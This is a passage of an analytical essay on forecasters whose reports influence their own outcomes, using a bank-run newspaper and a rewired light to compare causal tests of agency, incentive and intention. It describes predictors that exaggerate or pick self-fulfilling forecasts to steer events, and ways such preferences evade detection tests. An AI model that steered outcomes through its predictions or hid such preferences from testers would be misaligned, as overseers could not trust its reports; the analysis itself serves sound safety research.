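| 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.018 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 1.366 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.018 |

A newspaper that retrains on results and starts at 0.3 for a run lowers its report to 0.246, 0.195, 0.155 and eventually 0.1. Its reports stay below 0.6, so the light behaves the same way throughout. The newspaper's final report for a run is 0.1 in both conditions, and its final forecast for the light is 0.5 in A and 1 in B.

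A forecaster that selects the accurate report with the lowest loss gives 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. In A, it makes a run nine times as likely as it needs to be, because that makes the light more predictable. Depositors respond to reports in the same way in both cases, so their behaviour can't explain the switch, and the old report would still have been accurate.

The rule that an accurate forecast's expected score depends only on that forecast still holds under the swap, but here the forecast is a pair of numbers. If the forecaster prints 0.1 for a run, the accurate pair is (0.1, 0.5) in A and (0.1, 1) in B. The design confines the change to the forecast for the light, where it is only tracking, so the forecast of a run can stay the same.

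The difference also appears in the mechanised graph of Kenton and colleagues if the two forecasts are separate variables. The graph has an arrow from the light's mechanism to the rule for reporting runs for the forecaster that selects by loss, but not for the retrained newspaper. The arrow is non-terminal because the forecaster would ignore the light if its score no longer depended on anything. The light is only a means to a better score, as the ice was to the cheese. A scored forecaster that tracks and one that steers get the same decision and utility labels, but their non-terminal arrows can differ.

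### What each selection process does

The different ways of arriving at a forecast respond to the swap as follows:

| How the report of a run comes about | Report in A | Report in B |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Retraining from 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Small gradient steps from 0.3 that treat outcomes as fixed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tossing a coin between 0.1 and 0.9 | either | either |
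| Choosing the accurate report with the lowest loss | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Choosing the report with the lowest loss, accurate or not | 0.973 | 0.055 |
| Small steps from 0.3 that count the report's influence | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Choosing between candidates at 0.1 and 0.9 on an archive from when the paper printed 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Choosing between the same candidates by deploying both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Choosing the accurate report that best protects the bank | 0.1 | 0.1 |

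Three of these processes give a different result after the swap, and in each of them something compares the losses that different reports lead to. In the contest between deployed candidates, nothing inside either program responds to the swap, and neither changes its forecast of a run. The contest as a whole responds because the developers choose a different winner. The light also makes such a contest much quicker. The difference of 0.693 nats reaches twice its standard error after about eight forecasts from each candidate, whereas the slight advantage of a report of 1 over an accurate one took hundreds of forecasts to reach that level.

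One run in each condition isn't enough, because the coin-tosser will print different figures in A and B half the time by chance. The experimenter needs to compare the probability of printing 0.9 in each condition, which for the coin-tosser is the same in both.

A forecaster can also switch without any aim beyond accuracy. Bunthut's imagined machine predicts its own announcements from a description of itself. If it were described as always picking the easiest accurate forecast, it would print 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and would be right each time. The machine steers in the sense that matters here because its report depends on what announcing it would bring about, even though this behavior comes from the description and not from an aim of making forecasts easy. Some readers may still call this a false positive.

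### A related symmetry

Recent work on safe predictors contains an idea similar to the swap. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster so that the effects of releasing its forecasts never influence what it learns. The paper also defines having no preference about the future as a property of such a forecaster's answers.

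One definition starts from relabellings of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior, which is the set of probabilities the predictor assigns before it sees any data. For example, we could exchange heads and tails for a coin that nobody has tossed yet, or exchange two solutions of a fixed-point equation if the prior gives them equal probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling a question in this way never changes the predictor's answer. An ideal honest predictor, which only updates its prior on the data, has this property, but a predictor that favours one of two equally probable fixed points because of its consequences does not.

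Like the swap, this condition requires a forecaster to be indifferent to differences that don't affect accuracy. But it is neutral only to the extent that the prior is even. Calm and panic at a bank need not be equally probable in advance, so the condition may not affect a choice between 0.1 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues also note that relabelling can't change a future variable that the past already determines.

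Consequence-invariance is meant as a specification, not as a practical test for a system that can be examined only from outside, because showing a violation requires finding a symmetry that moves the relevant events. An experimenter who controls the light can avoid this search by building two sets of consequences and swapping them, but the result then covers only a preference that the light can affect. Passing is a modest achievement in either case, because a predictor that gives the same answer to every question is consequence-invariant, and a newspaper that prints 0.1 every day regardless of the facts would pass the swap test.

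### Forecasters that the swap misses

The program that searches the accurate figures for the one that keeps the bank open also passes. It prints 0.1 in both conditions, because the light makes no difference to the bank. Of all the forecasters in the table, it is the most clearly designed to affect what happens to depositors, yet it reports the same chance of a run as a newspaper that happened to start at 0.3. The light can reveal only a preference for predictable events, the preference that *Predictors as Agents* warned about. In any test of this kind, the tester has to suppose a goal first and then change how well each report serves it.

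A forecaster's objective might also include both its score and whether there is a bank run. Suppose it minimizes its expected loss plus w nats for every bank run. In condition A, this total is 0.325 + 0.9w for a report of 0.9 and 1.018 + 0.1w for a report of 0.1. The forecaster reports 0.9 only if w is less than about 0.87. Above that value it reports 0.1 in both conditions, and the experimenter sees no sign that its objective includes its score. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by requiring that the variable under test matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.

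The experimenter can increase the difference in score by wiring up more lights. Ten lights, each with its own coin, would make the difference 6.93 nats, and the forecaster would then print 0.9 in A unless w were above about 8.7. If it still doesn't switch, either it doesn't choose reports for their score or it puts more weight than that on avoiding runs.

To find the bank's protector, the experimenter has to change what a run does to the bank. The rescue policy described earlier, which saves only banks that have suffered runs, does this and moves the program's report from 0.1 to 0.9. But this swap is much harder to carry out cleanly than the one with the light, because the forecaster has to know about the policy without the depositors finding out. Depositors would care about the rescue too, so if they learned of it they would react differently to the newspaper, the fixed points might move,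 and the experimenter would face the original false positive again.

Ties can hide a preference even when the experimenter has guessed the goal correctly. With no light, accurate reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, so a forecaster that selects by loss and always breaks ties in favour of the lower figure will report 0.1. If the experimenter then introduces condition B, which favours 0.1, the report stays the same and the forecaster seems indifferent to its score. Condition A, which favours 0.9, would have changed the report and revealed the preference. If the forecaster breaks ties upwards instead, B reveals the preference and A hides it. Comparing A with B works in both cases, because each report has an advantage of 0.693 nats in one of the conditions. A forecaster that breaks ties inconsistently causes the opposite problem, because its report can switch arbitrarily, which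 Kenton and colleagues rule out by assumption.

A forecaster's search method can also hide the fact that it is optimizing its score. In the table, the forecaster that takes small steps and counts its own influence stops at 0.055 in both conditions. A run then has a probability of 0.086, so the forecaster is exploiting depositors' reactions, but the light never affects its report. Below 0.6, a slightly higher report doesn't change the light, so a forecaster taking small steps can't detect the sudden change at 0.6. A gradual change would give it a slope to follow, but that slope would have to be steep enough to outweigh the pull towards 0.055.

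Finally, a forecaster can't respond to a change it doesn't know about. If it learns only from results, rewiring the light for a single night gives it no information before it reports, and even a long trial may give it too little. A newspaper that prints 0.1 every day in condition A sees a series of coin tosses. It has no evidence that a report of 0.9 would make the light certain, so it would keep printing 0.1 even if it always chose the report with the lowest loss it knew of. Heitzig raises the same difficulty in estimating a reaction function, because we observe outcomes only for the reports the forecaster actually makes.

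The forecast for the light, r, gives a partial check. If the newspaper prints 0.1 in both conditions, an accurate r is 0.5 in A and 1 in B. If r is the same in both, the program doesn't account for the change, and its steady report of a run is no evidence about its goals. If r is accurate in both, the program can predict what follows from 0.1, but it may still be unable to predict what would follow from 0.9. To settle this, the experimenter has to ask it directly or show it some results from nights when the newspaper printed 0.9.

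## What has to do the adapting: model, training process or surrounding system

A forecasting program that has stopped learning and receives no new information will give the same forecast for a bank however much the bank's depositors change. After enough bad forecasts, its developers would probably retrain or replace it. Whether the forecaster adapts when the consequences of its forecasts change therefore depends partly on whether we count only the program as the forecaster or also include the developers and the retraining.

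### The thermostat argument

Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem for a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.
2. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. The finished thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent.
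3. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat.
4. The thermostat together with the process that created it would therefore have adapted, so the two together are an agent.

They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A trained policy generally isn't, because it stays the same whatever its actions lead to.

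Step 2 changes the heater after the thermostat exists and step 3 changes it before anyone has designed the thermostat, so the two verdicts don't conflict. Step 3 also assumes that the designers hear about the change. The equivalent assumption for a trained forecaster is that the change shows up in the training data, which may not happen.

A bank-run forecaster can face a change much like the altered heater. Suppose depositors come to believe the newspaper is covering up for the banks, so that low figures frighten them and high figures reassure them. A report of p now has the effect that 1 − p used to have, and printing 0.1 leads to a run nine times in ten. None of the three reports that were accurate before is accurate now, and the only accurate report is about 0.489. This reversal tests for tracking, because a forecaster has to change its report to stay accurate. The test for steering is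 still the light in the locked room, with its two wirings A and B.

The time a forecaster needs also matters. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, compare a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and they suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by making changes at different timescales. Four kinds of forecaster differ widely in this respect:

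| Forecaster | Response to the reversal | Time needed | Report of a run when the light's wiring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with no information about its influence | none | never responds | same in A and B |
| Model retrained on the outcomes of its reports | changes every round, and may or may not settle | several rounds | same in A and B |
| Frozen language model whose prompt describes the consequences | can move to 0.489 | one answer | depends on how it chooses |
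| Frozen predictor plus a program that picks the accurate report with the lowest loss | can move to 0.489 | one search | 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B |

### A frozen model

Suppose developers train a program on bank records from before the newspaper published any forecasts, and never update it. After the reversal it still prints 0.1, and its expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.73. Rewiring the light doesn't change its forecast either.

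Adding the training process helps less here than it does with the thermostat. The records date from before there were any forecasts, so they would have been the same however depositors were going to react to them, and training would have produced the same program. Training does respond to the scoring rule, so the definition still counts the program and its training together as an agent whose goal is its score, though nothing in that agent depends on how the forecasts affect depositors.

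To find something that adapts, we have to include the developers, who might notice the program's errors and build a replacement. This could take years, and the developers would be adapting, not the program. It would be misleading to call the program an agent because someone might one day have replaced it.

### A model retrained on its own results

A newspaper that replaces its figure each year with last year's frequency of runs responds to the reversal immediately, but badly. Its report of 0.1 causes runs at nine banks in ten, so next year it prints 0.9. That reassures people, so only one bank in ten suffers a run, and the newspaper goes back to 0.1 and keeps alternating between the two figures. MacDermott and colleagues suggest judging how effective an adaptation is by comparing performance with and without it. By that measure, this newspaper does as badly as the frozen program, with an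 expected squared error of 0.73 every year. A newspaper that trains in small gradient steps, with the same step size of 0.05 as before, gets within one percentage point of 0.489 after seven steps, and its error settles at about 0.25.

In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis that Everitt helped supervise, Ånestrand (2024) works out when a learning process of this kind becomes something we can describe as an agent with a goal. First, the rule under study must stop changing once learning is over. Someone who constantly and drastically changes their mind isn't consistently aiming at anything, and Ånestrand would model such a person as part of the environment. Second, the rule must depend on the environment, because a rule that ends up the same in every environment isn't adapting to a goal. The alternating newspaper fails the first requirement, the frozen program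 fails the second, and the newspaper that takes small steps meets both. The first requirement is strict, but Ånestrand accepts that the analysis may still be useful for systems that change slowly enough.

His models allow a learning process to have several possible end states, so they suit the bank run before the reversal, when retraining could settle at 0.1 or 0.9. Kenton and colleagues assume that their equations have a single solution after every intervention, so a modeller has to include the retrained newspaper's starting figure to fit it into their framework.

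In this case, the whole loop of published forecasts, recorded outcomes and retraining adapts, while the program itself stays fixed between updates, like the thermostat. If an experimenter changed how depositors react and checked the next morning, the program would not have responded. Over several years the loop does respond, but only by adjusting its forecasts to track the recorded outcomes.

### A language model told what its forecast will cause

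A frozen language model can adapt without retraining if its prompt describes how people will react to its forecast. Given the depositors' original reactions, a capable model could work out that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate, and given the reversed reactions, it could work out 0.489. The model adapts within a single answer, and the adaptation lasts only as long as the description stays in the prompt.

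MacDermott and colleagues think language models probably belong with agents that learn from others, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from humans during training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly says they are capable of contextual adaptation, which changes behaviour without changing the model's parameters. It places a robotic gripper at the next level, parametric adaptation, because the gripper can update its policy when one of its fingers becomes less responsive.

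But the model's weights don't change when it reads the prompt, so it is again hard to tell a changed rule from a changed input. The same problem arises with much simpler forecasters. A program with fixed code that always prints last year's frequency of runs is never trained, yet it prints the same figures as the newspaper that retrains fully every year.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of people is a reason to count the prompted model's response as adaptation. They classify humans as agents because humans usually change their behaviour when suitably informed about new consequences, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. They don't first ask whether a person has a fixed way of using what they hear. Ånestrand points out that a person may use memories in much the same way from day to day while the memories accumulate, so on some diagrams even a human policy hardly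 changes. If a person's response to being told about new consequences counts as adaptation, so should the response of a language model that responds as appropriately.

However, the model responds to the prompt's description of the depositors, not to the depositors. If the prompt described a reversal that hadn't happened, the model would print 0.489 and runs would follow 46% of the time. If the reversal did happen and nobody updated the prompt, the model would behave like the frozen program. Its adaptation therefore depends on whoever writes the prompt. But a firm also depends on others to learn how its customers have changed, and we don't deny that it adapts when it finds out.

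Moving to 0.489 would still only be tracking. An experimenter could look for steering by describing the two wirings of the light and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Only a model that preferred predictable outcomes would have a reason to change its report of a run. The description would tell the model the consequences but not which to prefer, so a preference would have to come from its training or from other instructions in the prompt. The developers or the operator would then be the source of the goal, even though the model did the adapting.

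How well language models can do this is an empirical question. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* rates their understanding of consequences as "association", meaning correlations between prompts and responses, which it ranks below the causal models it attributes to autonomous cars and grippers. A model limited in this way might read that low figures now cause panic and still give a low figure, because low figures usually go with sound banks. But these ratings are a classification, and the paper doesn't test them on forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Experiments that vary only the prompt would be much better evidence.

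### A predictor inside a selection program

Selection can also happen outside the model. Suppose a frozen predictor estimates only conditional probabilities, such as the chances of a run and of the light coming on if the newspaper printed 0.3. A short program queries the predictor for many figures between 0 and 1, keeps those that match the resulting predicted chance of a run, and prints the one with the lowest expected loss.

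If the predictor has current information, the pair moves to 0.489 after the reversal, and it switches between 0.9 and 0.1 when someone rewires the light. It adapts quickly by planning, without help from its creators. Unlike the thermostat, it therefore meets the definition on its own, as long as it receives information about the change.

If we replace the predictor with an equally accurate one, the reports stay the same. If we replace the selection rule with one that prints the lowest accurate figure, the report is 0.1 under both wirings, although the predictor and the new rule together still track the reversal. The preference for predictable outcomes is therefore in the selection rule, where people can read and change it. But the rule needs the predictor's answers to apply that preference. If the predictor's information were out of date, the program would keep printing 0.9 after the wiring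 had changed from A to B.

A detailed causal diagram may not show this cooperation, as with the critic and the actor in Kenton and colleagues' example. If we hold the predictor's answers fixed, the selection program prints the same figure whatever happens to depositors or the light, and the predictor has no preference about which figure the newspaper prints. Only a coarser diagram that treats the predictor and the selection program as one system shows that the report depends on its own consequences.

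*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses the more general concern that several simpler agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually. Its approach is behavioural and is based on whether we can view a group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed. On that approach, the predictor and the selection program are a good candidate for a single agent, because the switch between 0.9 and 0.1 makes sense as a way for the pair to reduce its loss.

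### Does every designed object become part of an agent?

Counting the creation process as part of the agent seems to make agency far too common. A carpenter would have given a chair longer legs if people were taller, so the chair and the carpenter together would have adapted. The same is true of bridges, spoons and tide tables. If every designed object is part of an agent, we learn almost nothing from finding that a forecaster is too.

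Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient. On this view, a chair has a supportive shape because the carpenter was trying to support people, not because the chair is.

This reply is stronger for forecasters than for chairs, because the same finished program can have very different origins. Three newspapers might each use a frozen program that always prints 0.1:

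- The first trained its program in small steps from a starting figure of 0.3, in a way that ignored the forecast's influence.
- The second tried out programs that printed 0.1 and 0.9 while the light had wiring B, and kept the one with the lower loss.
- The third chose 0.1 because its owners wanted the bank to survive.

None of the finished programs responds to anything, so no experiment on them could tell them apart. The processes that produced them differ, however. The second newspaper would have ended up with 0.9 under wiring A. The third would have chosen 0.9 if the bank had needed a run to qualify for a rescue and depositors hadn't known this. The first would have printed 0.1 in either case. We have to include the creation process to find out that two of these programs print 0.1 because of what printing it causes.

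The example also limits the objection, because the process that creates something doesn't adapt every feature of it to every consequence. The first newspaper was trained to score well, and its training would have produced a different figure under some other scoring rules, but the calm that followed its forecasts played no part in the choice of 0.1. Before we attribute a feature of a forecast to anyone's goal, we should therefore say what change would have made that feature different.

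The reply leaves a practical problem. We need to look at how a forecaster was created to explain why it prints a certain figure, but we need to test the running system to predict what it will do when people start to react differently. The third newspaper's program was built to protect the bank, but if low figures begin to cause panic, it will go on printing 0.1 and do the bank great harm. A language model with an up-to-date prompt might respond to the change the same day, even if nobody had trained it to care about banks.

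Defining the system too broadly also makes the answer trivial. Most newspapers have an editor who would withdraw a forecast that was ruining banks, so the company adapts even if its forecasting program doesn't. Abel and colleagues argue that there is often more than one reasonable boundary between an agent and its environment. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. They also acknowledge that choosing a boundary may differ in kind from the other choices in their account, because it determines which system we are asking about.

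*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this dependence on a frame makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It looks for agency instead in how a system processes information from outside. The objection would be serious if two people could agree on every experiment on one system and still disagree about whether it adapted. But if one person says that a frozen program doesn't adapt and another says that the newspaper around it does, they are describing different systems and can both be right.

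## Other criteria: incentive, intention and choice among self-fulfilling beliefs

Under the causal definition, a forecaster is an agent if it would change its reports when their consequences changed. Some of the researchers who developed it have also studied what a system gains from influencing something, whether it intends to do so, and how well a goal predicts its behaviour. These criteria sometimes give different results for the bank-run forecaster. Separate work in philosophy and decision theory treats choosing a self-fulfilling belief as an action in its own right.

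### What an optimal forecaster would gain

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) start from a causal diagram in which the modeller has already marked one decision and at least one utility. They then look for what all policies that maximize expected utility share. The paper is meant to help designers find unwanted incentives in a system, and it is also the source of the plan to reward a recommender for predicted clicks.

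A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. If a forecaster can see a bank's accounts and is scored for accuracy, the bank's financial condition has a response incentive, because an optimal forecaster tracks it, giving weak banks a higher figure than sound ones. A variable has positive value of control if the system could raise its expected utility by deciding how the variable behaves. Rain has positive value of control for a rain forecaster, because the forecaster's best expected quadratic score would rise from 0.58 to 1 if it could make every day wet.

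Everitt and colleagues define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, for variables that the decision can influence. This excludes rain, which a forecaster can't influence. Suppose a system makes a decision and gets utility U. Let U(X_d) be the utility it would get from the same decision if a variable X behaved as if the system had chosen some other option d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U.

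For the bank-run forecaster, U is the quadratic score and X is whether a run happens. The optimal report is 1, which gives a run probability of 0.946 and an expected score of 0.892. If the newspaper printed 1 but depositors reacted as if it had printed 0.1, the run probability would fall to 0.1 and the expected score to −0.8. The forecaster therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the run.

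Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. In the bank's diagram, the chain goes from the report through the run to the score. If depositors ignore the newspaper, no arrow leads from the report to the run, so the forecaster has no incentive on the run, although it still earns a score. The criterion distinguishes the bank-run forecaster from the rain forecaster, although the algorithms in *Discovering Agents* give both the same labels. It also excludes side effects. If a run closes the bank but the closure doesn't affect the score, the forecaster has no incentive on the closure, even if its report makes the closure very likely.

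For a forecaster that maximizes its score, the instrumental control incentive criterion agrees with the test that swaps the wiring of the light in the locked room. The forecaster can gain from its influence, and it changes its report of a run when the gains change. But a newspaper that retrains from 0.3 can have the same diagram and scoring rule, and therefore the same incentive, yet print 0.1 under both wirings. The incentive describes what an optimal policy would gain, and training may produce a system that never pursues that gain.

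The criterion also doesn't measure how large the gain is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The bank-run forecaster can raise its expected score from 0.82 to 0.892 by using its influence. In the traffic example, where drivers avoid a road when the forecast is bad, the expected score rises only from 0.52 to 0.5225. Both forecasters have the incentive, though the traffic forecaster could easily fail to detect it.

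### Whether the forecaster intended the outcome

Intention concerns a system's actual reasons for acting. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause o. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car too. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

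The full definition covers agents with several reasons and outcomes that depend on chance. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed. The agent intended the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in certain circumstances, if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in those circumstances as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of variables or circumstances would do. The last condition keeps out side effects and things that would have happened anyway. It follows that an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence, so the rain forecaster never intends rain. Ward and colleagues also show that an intended outcome must lie on a path from the decision to a utility, which is the same graphical condition as for an instrumental control incentive.

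The first case is the forecaster that prints 1. Suppose banks differ in a hidden level of resistance, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bank suffers a run if its level is below f(p). Printing 1 then causes runs at all banks with levels below 0.946, and printing 0.9 causes runs at all those below 0.9. If printing 0.9 were guaranteed to cause the same runs as printing 1, its expected score would rise from 0.82 to about 0.894, slightly more than the 0.892 for printing 1. By the intention test, the forecaster therefore intended the runs at the banks between 0.9 and 0.946, fewer than one bank in twenty. This result is correct, because the forecaster exaggerated to get those extra runs.

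An honest forecaster is harder to test, because the outcome it might intend is also the one its report has to match. If a retrained newspaper prints 0.1 and the experimenter simply guarantees that no bank will suffer a run, the accurate report becomes 0 and the newspaper moves to it. The newspaper is only tracking the changed risk, but a careless reader could conclude that it had printed 0.1 to keep the banks calm, since it stopped once calm was certain.

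The formal definition avoids this mistake because it fixes each outcome at what it would be under the current report. In that case, the least resistant tenth of banks suffer runs whatever the newspaper prints, and the rest don't. A report of 0.1 is still accurate and retraining still produces it, so there is no intention under this definition.

But the same precaution can make the definition miss a real preference. Suppose the accurate reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and a forecaster chooses 0.1 because its expected score is 0.82, compared with 0.68 for 0.8. To test whether the forecaster intended the resulting calm, we guarantee the same calm after a report of 0.8. This makes that report badly wrong and lowers its expected score to −0.16. The alternative has become much worse instead of just as good, so under the definition the forecaster didn't intend the calm, even though it chose 0.1 because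 of what reporting 0.1 would bring about.

Ward and colleagues want intention to cover means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip getting them if they were sure to arrive anyway. Calm is similarly a means to a good score, but the forecaster can't skip predicting calm, because it would need that prediction to earn the score even if calm were certain.

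The test works better when the goal is something other than the event in the forecast. Under wiring A, a forecaster that chooses the accurate report with the lowest loss prints 0.9, because a high figure makes the light certain to come on. If the light were also certain to come on after a report of 0.1, the total loss for that report would fall from 1.018 to 0.325, the same as for 0.9. The forecaster therefore intended the light to come on. The bank run was a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. That may not excuse the forecaster, since the legal concept of indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain.

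The same method identifies the goal of the newspaper program that protects the bank. If the bank were guaranteed to survive after any report, reporting 0.9 would achieve the program's goal as well as reporting 0.1. The 0.9 report would also still be accurate, because the guarantee affects the bank's survival but not the risk of a run. Here the intention test gives the same result as swapping the rescue policies.

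All this assumes we know what the forecaster wants and believes. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which a system intended an outcome if its policy would change were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system adapts optimally to every intervention and departs from an alternative policy only for a strictly better result. A forecaster that breaks ties upwards can violate the second condition. With the light guaranteed, 0.1 and 0.9 have equal losses, so it would keep printing 0.9, and the behavioural test would fail to detect that it intended the light.

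Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, the model's first answer was intended to get the user medical help. In another trial, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm.

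The translation case has the same structure as the honest newspaper's move from 0.1 to 0. In both, fixing the outcome also changes something else that the output depends on, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence about intention.

### How well a goal predicts the reports

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the graded measure from MacDermott and colleagues, can give a verdict on a record of reports without asking what the forecaster believes. For a single choice among n reports, it is

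MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(D) − log(1/n)]

Here D is a report that the forecaster actually gives, and π_β is the predicted distribution over reports if the forecaster pursues the goal with competence β. Under π_β, each report has a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the report's expected utility. At β = 0 every report is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates entirely on the reports with the highest expected utility.

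Suppose a newspaper chooses among the accurate reports 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The measure's highest possible value is then log 3, or about 1.10. If a run would close the bank, its chances of survival under these reports are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. A newspaper that always prints 0.1 scores 1.10 for the goal of saving the bank, even if it prints 0.1 only because its retraining started at 0.3. One that always prints 0.9 also scores 1.10, because the measure counts reliably failing at a goal as equally strong evidence as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such cases a negative sign.

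These false positives arise because the newspaper is observed under only one set of conditions. The two swaps described earlier provide other conditions. The following calculation splits the trials evenly, either between the two wirings of the light or between the ordinary rules and the policy that rescues only banks that have suffered runs. Ties go to the lower figure.

| How the newspaper chooses its report | Saving the bank, ordinary rules only | Low loss, both wirings | Saving the bank, both rescue policies |
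|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tossing a coin between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Accurate report with the lowest loss | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Accurate report that best protects the bank | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

Under ordinary rules, three of the four newspapers appear to pursue the bank goal equally. With the swaps, a newspaper gets a high value for a goal only if it chooses what to print by that goal. The small values of 0.05 arise because no newspaper ever prints 0.6, which is usually a poor choice for keeping losses low. Once we include the interventions, the measure agrees with the adaptation test and also estimates how strong the evidence is.

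MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a set of variables carries all of a decision's influence on some target, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the diagram with the ordinary closure rule, the report affects the bank's survival only through the run, so a newspaper must be at least as goal-directed towards the run as towards the bank's survival. The same doesn't follow for a score, because the report also affects the score directly. A forecaster can therefore pursue its score without pursuing calm or panic, just as the rain forecaster pursues its score without pursuing any particular weather.

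The measure depends heavily on which variables we choose. Any newspaper that always prints the same figure is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own output, which is uninformative. A low value can also mean that we left out the variable that the system's goal concerns. The calculation doesn't need a full causal model, but it does need the results of running different policies. A newspaper's archive isn't enough, because it doesn't include what would have followed the figures that the newspaper never printed.

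### Choosing a belief that will come true

Abram Demski, the author of the Predict-O-Matic story, has described a decision theory in which choosing among fixed points is how an agent acts. He calls it fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, and credits the name and many of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant. Most decision theories take an agent's probabilities as given and then pick an action. FixDT starts instead with a map b from probabilities to probabilities, where b(p) is what the agent thinks would be likely if it settled on p. Its choice of p must meet two constraints:

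- The epistemic constraint is that p must be a fixed point, b(p) = p, so that believing p doesn't make p wrong.
- The instrumental constraint is that, of all the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility, with p itself supplying the probabilities.

Demski's example is a robot whose motor responds to the robot's own beliefs about it. The motor turns on if the robot strongly believes it will, and stays off if the robot strongly believes it will stay off. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, so a robot that wants the motor on can turn it on by believing that it will turn on. The theory defines an action as any event that responds to the agent's beliefs, so it needs no separate list of actions.

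For the newspaper, b is its estimate of the reaction function f, and the epistemic constraint allows it to print only 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If its utility is −1 for each run and 0 otherwise, the expected utilities are −0.1, −0.6 and −0.9 respectively, so it prints 0.1. If its utility is its score, it prints 0.1 or 0.9. Demski imagines a television network that reports on bank runs and, when several reports would be accurate, picks the one with the fewest runs. On this theory, the network acts on the banks by choosing among accurate reports.

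His main doubt is whether an agent could learn which beliefs it is free to choose. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.9 and considers two hypotheses. One is the true reaction function, and the other is that the probability of a run is always halfway between the report and 0.9. Both predict a run with probability 0.9 when the report is 0.9, so the newspaper can't distinguish them however many outcomes it observes at that report. The second hypothesis wrongly rules out 0.1 as a self-fulfilling report, and the newspaper may never discover the error. It could learn more by occasionally printing an inaccurate report, but that would break the epistemic constraint.

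The stability of a fixed point matters too. An agent learns from experience to favour hypotheses that push towards the stable points, 0.1 and 0.9, over those that push towards the unstable one, 0.6. Demski concludes that an agent can probably learn only the stable fixed points, though the best one might be unstable. In his story, calm is an unstable fixed point and the network's forecasts keep turning out about 5% too low, so honest reporters predict more and more runs. The executives could order them to cut every forecast by 10%, but then the reporters would no longer be giving honest probabilities, and viewers might add the 10% back.

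One commenter saw nothing wrong with restricting the agent to stable fixed points. The commenter described an agent that observes two systems without knowing which one it can control and which one behaves like a fair coin. If the agent considers both possibilities and updates on what it sees, it can work out which system responds to its beliefs.

The philosopher David Velleman connected action with self-fulfilling belief in his 1989 essay *Epistemic Freedom*. According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman understands an intention as an agent's belief that it will do something because it has that very belief. For example, someone ordering ice cream says "chocolate" because she expects to, and would have said "raspberry" if she had expected to say that. She could therefore correctly affirm either of two incompatible statements about what she is going to do.

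This is very close to the newspaper's position. It could correctly print 0.1 or 0.9, but part of the evidence for either figure doesn't exist until the newspaper prints it. Velleman's account of intention also explains how the choice can be open even if earlier causes determine it. A program's code may determine which figure it will print, but the facts about the bank don't make that figure the only correct one.

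However, the comparison is loose in two ways. The customer's belief is about her own action, whereas a forecast of a bank run is about the actions of depositors rather than the forecaster's own. An intention also commits a person to one course of action, which a report of 0.6 does not. FixDT can accommodate both differences because it allows any event to depend on a belief and uses probabilities throughout.

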